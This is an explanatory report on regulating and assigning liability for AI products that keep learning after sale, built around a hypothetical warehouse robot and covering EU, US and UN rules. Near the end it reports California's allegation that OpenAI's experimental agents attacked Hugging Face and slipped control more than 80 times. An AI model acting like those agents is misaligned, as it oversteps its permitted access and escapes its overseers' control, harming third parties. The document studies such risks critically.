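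When the FDA first proposed these plans in a 2019 discussion paper, it observed that the AI software it had authorised typically used only "locked" algorithms, its term for frozen models. One of the first plans it approved, in February 2020, was for Caption Health's software, which guides medical staff in taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA highlighted that plan as a way to incorporate future modifications. An approved plan may therefore mean only that the manufacturer can release tested updates sooner, and it is not evidence that the device learns from its patients.

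Approval means that the FDA accepted the update method in advance, not that the updates turned out well. To find out whether the method works, researchers would have to compare the updated versions with the originals on the same patients, including patients unlike those in the company's test set.

### Japan and Britain

Japan introduced a similar scheme for medical devices, known as IDATEN, in 2020. The manufacturer asks the regulator to confirm a plan for future changes. When the manufacturer makes one of those changes, it notifies the regulator instead of applying for approval again. The notice is a small burden, and it lets the regulator know which version is in use.

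Britain's regulator, the MHRA, named the adaptive AI project in its 2022 programme for software and AI after the ship of Theseus, the ancient riddle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every plank. In October 2023 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published five principles for change control plans. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed with the product's whole life in mind. The principles are guidance and don't by themselves exempt any change from review.

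All these schemes concern medical devices and depend on a public authority that examines the plan. European machinery law usually gives nobody that role. If the warehouse robot doesn't need a notified body, its manufacturer carries out the assessment itself and would be approving its own plan. A written plan could still be useful, because an inspector could compare it with the robot's logs. But it would lack the outside judgement that makes the American plans credible.

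### A plan for the warehouse robot

The manufacturer could nevertheless write a short plan as part of its risk assessment. It might look like this:

- **Permitted range:** The robot may learn which aisles to use and may adjust its passing distance between 0.5 and 1.0 metre. It may not change its person detection, its brakes or its maximum speed.
- **Test before each update:** The robot records the distance it would like to use but doesn't apply it. Once a week, the manufacturer tests the proposed distance on a track with dummies that stand, kneel and move out from behind shelves.
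- **Acceptance threshold:** The robot must stop at least 20 centimetres short of the dummy in all 300 test runs. Its average margin must also be no smaller than that of the original version.
- **Return to the previous version:** Each robot stores its last accepted settings and its factory settings. A supervisor can restore either, and the robot restores the last accepted settings by itself if its emergency stops double within a shift.

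The threshold uses a margin in centimetres because counting collisions would provide too little information. A robot that hit the dummy in 1 per cent of runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a collision (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a robot that completed them all without one could still have a collision rate of nearly 1 per cent. At that rate, if ordinary passes were as demanding as the tests, a robot that passed one person on each of its 80 daily trips could hit somebody almost every day. The margin is more informative because a robot that always stops 20 centimetres short of the dummy is clearly doing better than one that stops 2 centimetres short, though neither touches it.

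Testing 35 robots separately would take 10,500 runs a week. The manufacturer could instead test only the shortest passing distance that any of them proposed, since it is reasonable to assume that passing further away is no more dangerous.

The plan would also expose the faulty learning rule. After five eight-hour days without complaints, the robot would have made 400 trips, and its proposed setting would be the minimum of 0.5 metres. An engineer who saw that proposal at the first weekly review would have good reason to check what the robot was counting as approval.

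The robot would have to wait up to a week before it could use what it had learned. To reduce this delay, the manufacturer could let cautious changes, such as braking earlier or keeping further away, take effect at once and test only bolder ones first. That exception needs a limit, because a robot that brakes too readily may stop suddenly in front of a forklift.

### Changes that a plan doesn't foresee

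A plan covers only the changes that someone foresaw. This is partly an advantage, because a change outside the plan isn't exempt and may need a new assessment. The robot's plan permits changes to only two things, so if its speed starts to rise, the manufacturer knows that the plan doesn't cover the increase.

Cases are harder when every setting stays in range and the danger comes from elsewhere. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates how risky an operation will be. The second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and the third uses the same estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm if the patient gets worse afterwards. The fourth uses the third system's output to help allocate beds.

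Now the first vendor recalibrates its system using data from newer patients, under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. Taken alone, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the anaesthetic and alarm systems were validated with the old estimates. If the updated system places a patient in a lower risk class, that patient gets a looser alarm threshold, even though the alarm system itself has not changed.

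A plan could partly address this by listing the other systems that rely on the product and requiring that their vendors be warned before each update. The hospital would then have to test the systems together, since it may be the only party that knows how they are connected. The same applies to a warehouse where another company's forklifts plan their routes around the robots. No plan can list every such connection, so advance approval works best for products that operate fairly independently.

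### A preference for frozen models

Advance approval may also discourage learning altogether. Writing a plan, testing a whole range and defending it to an assessor all cost money, and freezing the model avoids most of that expense. In *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*, a 2019 article in *Science*, Boris Babic and colleagues called the regulator's dilemma the "update problem". After finding a medical algorithm safe and effective, a regulator can allow only the version it examined or let the algorithm keep learning.

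A bias towards frozen models does little harm for brakes and person detection, but it would be wasteful for choosing aisles. Regulators can limit the bias by asking for evidence in proportion to the danger of each change. A manufacturer would then need 300 test runs to change a robot's passing distance, but none to let the robot prefer aisle 4.

A well-designed plan can also make change easier. If each retraining might require a new assessment, a cautious company will retrain rarely. With an approved plan, the company knows in advance which updates it can release. This gives American manufacturers an incentive to write one.

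### Small changes that add up

Suppose the manufacturer updates the robot's person detection every month, and the plan allows any new version whose detection rate is at most half a percentage point below that of the previous one. The first version detects 99 per cent of people. After ten updates that each pass this test, the rate could be down to 94 per cent, and the robot would miss six people in a hundred instead of one.

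Comparing each new version with the original as well as the last one would prevent this. It adds almost no work if the manufacturer keeps the original software and the test images. However, the original test may become outdated. If the warehouse has since replaced its lighting, a version that does slightly worse on the old images may be the safer one today. The manufacturer should then run both versions on new images.

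Schnurr proposes backing up the AI Act with a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. This would suit the monthly updates, though Schnurr notes that regulators should weigh it against the extra burden. It wouldn't suit a product that learns by the minute, such as the fleet of robots with one shared setting, because an annual check would come far too late. For such products, the distance from the original settings should trigger the check, and software can measure that distance after every trip.

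Even that comparison covers only what the manufacturer chose to measure. Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to prioritize continuous risk monitoring over plans for future changes, partly because an algorithm's performance can shift when its environment changes. The robot's manufacturer needs both, because a weekly test with dummies won't reveal that packers have started wearing reflective vests that confuse the camera, and a rise in emergency stops will be hard to interpret unless the plan specifies how many are too many.

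## Monitoring, stopping and recalling products after sale

A product can pass every test before sale and still go wrong in use, so somebody has to notice the problem, find its cause and correct it. The AI Act sets duties for each of these steps. These duties won't apply directly to the warehouse robot, but machinery law is due to get equivalent rules, so the robot is still a useful test case.

### What the logs must capture

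Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations where a system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and help the provider and deployer monitor it.

The reference to substantial modification is useful for products that learn in use, since a log of every passing distance would show when the robot went below 0.5 metres. However, the article prescribes particular entries only for remote biometric identification, so other providers have to work out which events are relevant. If the robot's manufacturer logged only error codes and emergency stops, the log might be empty for the whole shift, because the passing distance can shrink without causing either.

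The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, but only if the logs are under their control. If the robot stores its logs on a computer in the warehouse, the manufacturer may have no logs to keep. Six months may also be too short to reveal slow drift. The robot's settings take up little space, so the manufacturer could save a copy every month for the robot's whole life, even if it deletes the records of individual trips.

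### The provider's analysis

Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform, for as long as the systems are in use. The analysis must let them judge whether a system still meets the Act's requirements, so waiting for complaints is not enough. Where relevant, it must include the system's interactions with other AI systems, which would cover a fleet of robots with one shared setting.

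Each provider needs a written monitoring plan. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026, listing the elements every plan had to include. The July 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Union's legislators argued in the preamble to the amendments that this change would let providers design monitoring that suits their organisation.

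A binding list could have required every provider of a product that learns in use to compare it regularly with the version assessed before sale, whereas guidance can only recommend this. The guidance is also due just three months before the first high-risk duties begin, which leaves providers little time to build new logging into a product.

### Incident reports and the authority's response

A provider must report a "serious incident", which includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, and serious harm to property or the environment. If the robot ran into a packer and broke the packer's leg, that would presumably qualify. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did. The outer limits run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

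- 15 days in general
- 10 days if somebody has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure

The provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a recall.

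While investigating, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it tells the authorities first. This rule is fairly easy to follow with a frozen model. A robot that learns in use changes on every trip, so the manufacturer should switch off the learning and copy the settings before doing anything else. Resetting the gap to 1 metre would protect other packers, but without a copy it would also erase the setting that caused the injury.

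Near misses don't count as serious incidents. The robot could pass people at 0.3 metres for months without triggering a report, as long as it hurt nobody. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. A report may come early enough to protect people who work near other copies of the robot, but only after the packer's leg has been broken.

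Article 20 of the Act partly fills this gap. A provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, even if nobody has been hurt. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also inform the authorities. Machinery law imposes a similar duty. But under both laws the provider has to know about the problem, which depends on what it logs and whether anyone reads the logs.

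The duty to report serious incidents formally began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty probably has little practical effect yet.

### Consumer products that learn

Under the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), anyone assessing whether a consumer product is safe must consider its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" when the nature of the product requires it. To count as safe, the product must also be safe for the actual duration of its use. Together, these rules mean that a manufacturer must consider what its product could learn over the years as well as how it behaves when new.

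Learning is only one factor in the assessment, alongside others such as packaging and appearance. The Regulation doesn't require a log, a limit on learning or a person who can intervene.

The Regulation's monitoring duties are also more passive than those in Article 72. Manufacturers must give consumers a way to complain, investigate safety complaints and keep a register of them. They must act immediately if the information they have gives them reason to believe that a product is dangerous. A manufacturer that collects no data from its products will have less information, and so less reason to act. The Regulation does require a responsible business in the EU to check regularly, where the risks justify it, that products match their technical documentation. That check could reveal learned changes if the business tested used products as well as new ones, but the Regulation doesn't require this.

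Most of these duties don't apply to a consumer product that already has its own EU safety law, such as a robot lawnmower, which is covered by the law on machines. But the Regulation's rules on accidents and recalls can still apply. If the mower injures a child, the manufacturer must notify the authorities "without undue delay". In a recall, it must directly contact every affected customer it can identify. The written notice must carry the headline "Product safety recall" and must not play down the danger with words like "voluntary" or "precautionary".

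The manufacturer must normally let the customer choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund, free of charge. A software update can count as a repair if the customer can install it easily and safely. But if a mower learns in use, an update might not change its learned settings, and a replacement of the same type might learn the same faulty behaviour.

### How much use it takes to detect a change

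The manufacturer can detect the shrinking gap without statistics, because it only has to compare one number with the tested minimum. Rare faults are harder to detect. Suppose the robot brakes too late on 1 trip in 10,000, and that rate then doubles. Over 100,000 trips, the manufacturer should expect 10 faults at the old rate and 20 at the new one. But the count also varies by chance, so 13 faults could mean that the robot has become worse or could be due to chance alone.

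If the faults occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k faults is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. Adding up these probabilities shows how well an alarm would work. An alarm that sounds at 16 or more faults would go off about 5 per cent of the time when nothing has changed, and would catch the doubling about 84 per cent of the time. With a tenth of the data, it's impossible to do nearly as well:

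| Trips | Expected faults, old and new rate | Alarm sounds at | False alarms | Doublings caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 and 20 | 16 faults | 5% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 1 and 2 | 3 faults | 8% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 1 and 2 | 4 faults | 2% | 14% |

A fleet of 35 robots, each making 80 trips a day, completes 100,000 trips in about 36 working days. A single robot would need 1,250 working days, or about five years. Even 10,000 trips would take one robot six months, and a robot that learns in use may change several times in that period.

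Adding up the results from many robots solves this problem if they all run the same frozen model, because each trip is then evidence about the same software. It can fail if they learn separately. Suppose ten robots make 10,000 trips each and only one gets worse, doubling its fault rate. The expected total number of faults rises from 10 to 11, and the chance that the alarm sounds rises only from 5 to 9 per cent. If five robots double their fault rate and the other five stop having faults, the expected total doesn't change.

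Giving each robot its own alarm doesn't solve the problem either. With the alarm set at 4 faults, the manufacturer would miss a doubling of any one robot's fault rate 86 per cent of the time. Even if all ten robots were working normally, there would be a 17 per cent chance of at least one alarm sounding.

Counting a more frequent event would help more. If a robot brakes hard on 1 trip in 100, 1,000 trips give the same expected counts of 10 and 20, and one robot makes that many trips in less than three weeks. The manufacturer would first have to establish that hard braking is a good sign of danger. It could also group robots by their current settings and add up the results within each group.

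These calculations assume that every fault is recorded. If the manufacturer relies on reports from staff, and staff get so used to late braking that they report only half the cases, the fault rate could double without any increase in reports. Automatic logs avoid this problem, but only for faults that the robot can detect.

### Waymo in 2026

Regulators can restrict a product because of how it behaves in service, as California did with Waymo's driverless taxis. On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones. Restrictions and corrective measures followed, and in June the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars to stop this from happening again. In the United States, a recall can be a software update, so the cars don't necessarily return to a workshop.

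In November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

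Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, although the order covered only California. Its cars kept running on city streets. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Safety problems had already halted its California freeway rides once in 2026, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

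In Waymo's own published analyses, its cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But construction zones probably account for a tiny share of that driving, so the overall average is weak evidence of how safe the cars are there. The DMV could reasonably conclude that the cars were safe in general but dangerous to road workers.

The DMV did not mention learning in use among its stated reasons. When three cars enter the same closure, the most likely explanation is a flaw in their shared software, rather than behaviour that each car learned separately. If so, the problem was probably easier to monitor than separately learned behaviour would be, since every car's trips were evidence about the same software. Yet the measures taken after May did not prevent the incidents in November, so a regulator shouldn't treat a recall as proof that the fault is gone.

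The DMV didn't have to wait for an injury, because Waymo needs a permit from the department, which can change it to exclude one type of road. Under the AI Act, a car entering a construction zone without hurting anyone or damaging anything would probably not count as a serious incident. A European warehouse robot has no permit like Waymo's, so to restrict it, an authority would have to show that it breaks the rules or presents a risk.

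UN vehicle rules, which many countries outside the United States apply, combine approval before sale with monitoring afterwards. UN Regulation No. 157, on cars that can keep themselves in their lane without the driver's help, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents in service and report critical ones to the authority that approved the car. The UN's newer rules for automated driving in general, as drafted, also require in-service monitoring and reporting. Such monitoring would suit the warehouse robot well because it can cover near misses as well as injuries.

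### Stopping safely

Article 14 requires a high-risk system to stop in a safe state, but what is safe depends on the circumstances. A robot can safely halt in an empty aisle but not in front of a fire exit, and if all 35 robots stop at once, they may block the routes people would need in an emergency. Some products can't safely stop at all. A ventilator has to keep the patient breathing, so it needs a simple fixed programme to fall back on if its learned software goes wrong.

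Designers therefore need to plan several responses. The robot could first stop learning, then return to its tested settings, then slow down, and finally drive to a parking bay and switch off. An emergency stop that cuts the power should remain available, because a robot that is about to crush somebody must stop immediately.

Somebody also needs the power to stop the system. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers must suspend use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, and must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. In the warehouse, it makes sense to let anyone stop a robot but allow only a few trained people to restart it, because a mistaken restart puts the packers back in danger, while a mistaken stop usually delays work by a few minutes.

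### Restoring an earlier version

Stopping the robot gains time, but the warehouse operator will eventually want it back at work. The quickest repair is often to restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its GPT-4o update. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, but a robot manufacturer has to reach every robot, including any that are switched off or offline.

Restoring the software may not be enough if the robot stores what it has learned separately. With last month's software and today's settings, it would still pass people at 0.2 metres. Restoring the most recent backup of the settings may not help either. If the robot saves its settings every evening, even the first backup contains the 0.2-metre distance, because the gap fell below the tested minimum before lunch. The manufacturer should therefore restore the last tested version, however old it is. If the fleet shares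 one setting, the manufacturer must also correct the shared copy, or the robots will download the bad value again.

An old version may lack a later fix, such as the one that enabled the camera software to recognise kneeling workers, or have a security hole that the manufacturer has since closed. Staff may also have got used to the newer version's behaviour. The manufacturer should retest the old version before relying on it, ideally before an emergency.

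### Whether monitoring comes too late

The main objection to monitoring is that it detects a danger only after people have been exposed to it. In the calculation above, the manufacturer must record about 20 late-braking faults to be reasonably sure that the rate has doubled, and any of them could injure somebody. Workers near the robot might fairly say that they did not agree to take part in a test.

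The usual reply is staged release, in which the manufacturer sends an update to a few robots first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. This limits exposure, though less than one might expect. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 robots, each making 80 trips a day, and an update doubles their fault rate from 1 to 2 per 10,000 trips. If the manufacturer needs data from 100,000 trips to detect the increase, that takes little more than a day when all the robots have the update and 25 days when only 50 do. Either way, the update causes about 10 extra faults before the manufacturer can detect the problem.

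Staged release limits the harm afterwards, while the manufacturer confirms the cause and restores the old version. If that takes ten days, the full fleet would have another 80 extra faults in that time, but the 50 robots would have only 4. Staged release also works well against severe failures. If the update made the robots brake too late on 1 trip in 100, the 50 robots would have about 40 faults on the first day, compared with 800 for the full fleet, and anyone monitoring them would stop the release that evening.

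A product that learns in use changes without a scheduled release, so the manufacturer would have to introduce the learning in stages. In a fleet of 35 robots, it could let five learn while the other 30 kept their tested settings, then check what the five had learned before copying it to the rest. The five should include robots at difficult sites, because results from a bright, dry hall would be a poor guide to behaviour in the cold store. Packers at those sites would face the new behaviour first, which is a good reason to give the five robots a lower speed cap than the others.

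## Liability for behaviour learned after sale

A manufacturer that must pay for the harm its robot learns to cause has a reason to limit the learning, even if no rule specifies how. Liability can therefore achieve some of what control rules would. Suppose a separate controller that keeps the warehouse robot at least 0.5 metres from people costs €200 per robot, or €200,000 for 1,000 robots. Without it, those robots will injure about ten people over their working lives, at a cost of €50,000 per injury. A manufacturer that expects to pay the full €500,000 will fit the controller without being required to.

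A manufacturer's incentive to limit learning after sale depends on the kind of liability it faces. If it pays only when it has been careless, it can ignore any harm that reasonable care wouldn't prevent. Suppose that, for each robot, learning earns a careful manufacturer an extra €300 but causes €400 of such harm. The manufacturer will keep the learning on, because the injured people bear the €400. If it had to pay regardless of care, it would switch the learning off. EU product liability is in between, since victims don't have to prove carelessness but do have to prove that the product was defective.

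Both calculations assume that the manufacturer is the right party to pay for behaviour that nobody chose. A well-known philosophical argument denies this.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. An operator who uses the machine as specified accepts responsibility for the results, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does not behave as specified.

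A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so this division stops working. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that discovers that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a small child. The manufacturer never programmed the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on. The manufacturer also can't promise to remove all errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that traditional concepts can't close.

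*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that learning makes an AI's behaviour very difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control and predict. The second is that a person can be morally responsible for what an AI does only if they can control and predict its behaviour well enough.

Sven Nyholm's argument, recounted in Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), gives a reason to reject the second premise. He argues that people answer for others whom they supervise and direct, even without controlling every movement, and that the same can hold for machines. The robot dog's manufacturer chose to sell a robot that could change its gait around children, even though it didn't choose the gallop. Matthias nearly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the maker of a learning lift might be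 responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He calls that a different point, but it is the main point for product law, because liability depends on the product the manufacturer sold, including its capacity to learn.

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that either responsibility can be traced to a person, or nobody is a fitting target for blame and the demand for one is mistaken. Christian List suggests that some AI systems could bear responsibility themselves, much as organisations do. Neither position would get an injured child's hospital bill paid, unless the AI system held responsible also had money.

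It therefore helps to separate blame from payment. Danaher describes a European Commission report on driverless vehicles that distinguishes a "culpability gap", where there is nobody to blame, from a "compensation gap", where there is nobody to pay. He argues that some gaps in responsibility are welcome, because a machine can relieve people of tragic choices, such as which of two patients gets the only ventilator. His argument does not excuse a robot that passes too close to packers, because that case involves no tragic choice.

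The law can close the compensation gap without settling who is to blame. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) notes that civil liability often rests on a convention about who pays, which leaves the moral question open. Some philosophers consider that an evasion, but an injured packer mostly needs a rule about who pays. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people "deflationists" if they think existing institutions can handle the uncertainty that learning creates. In the EU, product liability law has to handle it.

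### Two defences in the old Directive

The EU's first Product Liability Directive, from 1985, contained two defences that suited makers of self-learning products. A producer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. Under the development-risk defence, it could also escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at that time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

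The warehouse robot's manufacturer could argue that the robot kept a safe distance of one metre when it left the factory, and learned the dangerous distance over 50 trips in the customer's building. The packer could reply, more convincingly, that the defect was the learning rule, which treated silence as approval and was in the robot from the first day. But the packer would have had to prove this, probably with technical documents that only the manufacturer held.

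### The new Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces an older Directive. As first published, it covered products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the old Directive continued to cover those that reached it before that date, so neither covered a robot sold on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing the start to "after 8 December". Robots sold before 9 December stay under the old Directive, so courts will apply both for years.

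Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. This answers Matthias almost directly, though a preamble only guides interpretation and the victim must still prove a defect.

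Courts used to judge a product's safety as of the day of sale, but the new law also takes into account how long the manufacturer keeps control of the product. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates, itself or through somebody else. For a robot that can receive updates, courts therefore judge the safety people may expect when that control ends, which may be years after the sale.

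Article 11 keeps the later-defect defence but narrows it. The manufacturer can't use it if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, and that cause is within the manufacturer's control. The preamble explicitly includes machine-learning algorithms.

A manufacturer probably couldn't avoid liability by selling a robot that learns but can't receive updates. The preamble treats software supplied by the manufacturer as within the manufacturer's control, and the faulty learning rule would already have existed at the time of sale. The design would also be foolish, because the manufacturer couldn't repair the robot remotely.

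The development-risk defence survives, but a manufacturer can't plead its own ignorance, because the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone. Article 11 refers to knowledge at the time of sale "or" during the period of control, but doesn't specify which counts if they differ. Suppose nobody could have known about a problem in 2027, when the robot was sold, but researchers discovered it in 2029, when the manufacturer could still have sent an update. Recital 52 of the preamble mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the defence would fail. But Recital 59 mentions both times, as the article does, so the courts will have to decide.

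The defence also depends on how specifically a court describes the defect. Perhaps nobody could have discovered in advance that a robot would learn to approach packers from behind. But engineers have long known that learning systems exploit flaws in their feedback, so the defence should usually fail if the court describes the defect as the lack of any safeguard against this.

Article 18 lets countries keep existing laws that remove the defence, and introduce new ones for specific categories of products if the new laws serve the public interest and are proportionate. A government could use this option for machines that learn in use. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence entirely, Hungary restricts it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

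### Easier proof

Victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. Once a victim has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if that is proportionate. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Under the preamble, a product that lacks a legally required log breaches such a rule.

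If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The preamble names machine learning as a source of such complexity and adds that victims do not have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

National governments have until 9 December 2026 to turn the Directive into their own law, so how much of it victims can use then will depend on their country. In about August, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 that had drafts, seven that had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, that had made no known progress. Some have probably finished since, as Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were heading for adoption in the autumn. A directive doesn't normally bind private companies until national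 law implements it. If a country is late, its courts must interpret the old law in line with the new Directive as far as they can, but victims may not get the Directive's full benefit.

### An injury at 0.36 metres

Suppose a manufacturer sells the robot in February 2027, in a country that has implemented the Directive. After 50 quiet trips, the robot passes a packer at 36 centimetres. The packer steps back 40 centimetres, and the robot breaks the packer's ankle.

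The packer can ask the court to order disclosure of the logs, which show that the robot was at 0.36 metres, and the test reports, which show that the tests stopped at 0.5 metres. This helps the packer because machinery law reserves its record of safety decisions for the authorities. But Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If the logs are on the warehouse's computer and the packer is suing only the manufacturer, the packer's access to them depends on national procedural law.

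The packer can prove a defect most easily by relying on the Machinery Regulation, which forbids a control system to make changes that could be hazardous. If the packer shows that the robot broke this rule, the court must presume that it was defective. The Regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027, so the packer would have to prove the defect another way if the robot was sold before then.

The link between the learning and the injury is clear here, because a robot passing at the tested distance of 0.5 metres would have missed the packer by 10 centimetres. If the packer had stepped back 60 centimetres, the robot would have hit them at the tested distance too, and the manufacturer could argue that the learning made no difference. The packer would then have to argue that passing people at that distance without slowing down was itself a defect.

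Neither defence should succeed. The software was within the manufacturer's control, and simple arithmetic would have shown when the gap would fall below 0.5 metres. The manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes because the warehouse's supervisor ignored the screen, since Article 13 doesn't allow reductions for the acts and omissions of third parties. The packer's own carelessness could reduce the award, but the preamble treats a machine user's lapse of concentration as foreseeable, so manufacturers are supposed to design for it.

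The packer could recover medical costs and lost wages, and damages for pain if national law provides for them. If a workplace accident insurer has paid the packer and taken over the claim, it can sue the manufacturer instead. The warehouse couldn't recover the cost of a smashed pallet under the Directive, because the pallet is used only for professional purposes.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

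Suppose the robot injures a visiting lorry driver after the warehouse's supervisor dismisses an alarm. The driver might want to sue the warehouse as well as the manufacturer. The Product Liability Directive doesn't normally cover a company that only uses a product, so the driver would have to sue the warehouse under national law and usually prove fault.

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a second directive that would have helped with such claims. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and created a rebuttable presumption of causality. The driver would still have had to prove that the warehouse was at fault, but the directive could have helped them link that fault to the injury.

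Cristina Frattone points out in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the proposed directive's preamble excluded damage "caused by a human assessment" where the AI had only provided information or a recommendation. A company could therefore have reduced its exposure to liability under the directive by adding a human reviewer, even one who approved the AI's advice without checking it, though Frattone thinks courts could have interpreted the exclusion narrowly.

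In February 2025, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Parliament's internal market committee considered the proposal premature and unnecessary. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made the withdrawal official in October 2025. Frattone argues that victims lose more from the withdrawal than businesses do, especially when the product directive does not cover their losses. The proposal covered only procedure and left the basic rules on fault to each country, so it would not have created a uniform European standard for supervising AI.

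### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The models were experimental and the claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance law, so this is not a product liability case. But it tests whether a company can be held responsible for behaviour it did not predict.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges both that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". These claims are compatible, because OpenAI may have been unable to predict which company its agents would attack, or how, and still have had good reason to expect some attack if it tested such models in a poorly contained environment without proper oversight. Matthias's argument is therefore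 strongest for the particular act and much weaker for the general kind of harm. At a press conference, Attorney General Bonta rejected the notion that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The complaint about being singled out may be fair, but it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable when every major lab has identified it. The allegations remain unproven.

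Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California seeks court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The complaint mentions more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents. If a court counted 80 of them as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though a court might count differently. On that count, a court order to isolate and monitor the tests, which is itself a control rule, would matter far more than the penalties.

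### Whether liability can replace control rules

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison of liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and it costs little to run when accidents are rare. Regulation works better when companies can't pay for the harm they cause or are unlikely to face a lawsuit. Shavell concluded that it often makes sense to use both.

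For many learning products, the manufacturer's greater knowledge is a reason to rely on liability rather than rules set by officials. The robot's manufacturer knows its software better than any official does, and can choose between a fixed limit, a frozen model and a better source of feedback. Liability also covers dangers that no rule mentions. If robots begin startling packers from behind, the manufacturer has a reason to fix the problem before anyone drafts a requirement.

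Liability is a weaker deterrent for small companies that could not pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a start-up with €2 million in assets sells robots that have a 1 per cent chance of blocking an exit during a fire and causing €20 million of harm. The expected harm is €200,000, but the start-up can lose only its €2 million, so its expected loss is €20,000. It has no financial reason to spend €50,000 on a safeguard that would remove the risk. Article 8 of the new Directive lets countries compensate the victims of insolvent companies through special schemes, preferably without public money. Such a scheme would help the victims, but it would give the start-up more reason to buy the safeguard only if it charged riskier companies more.

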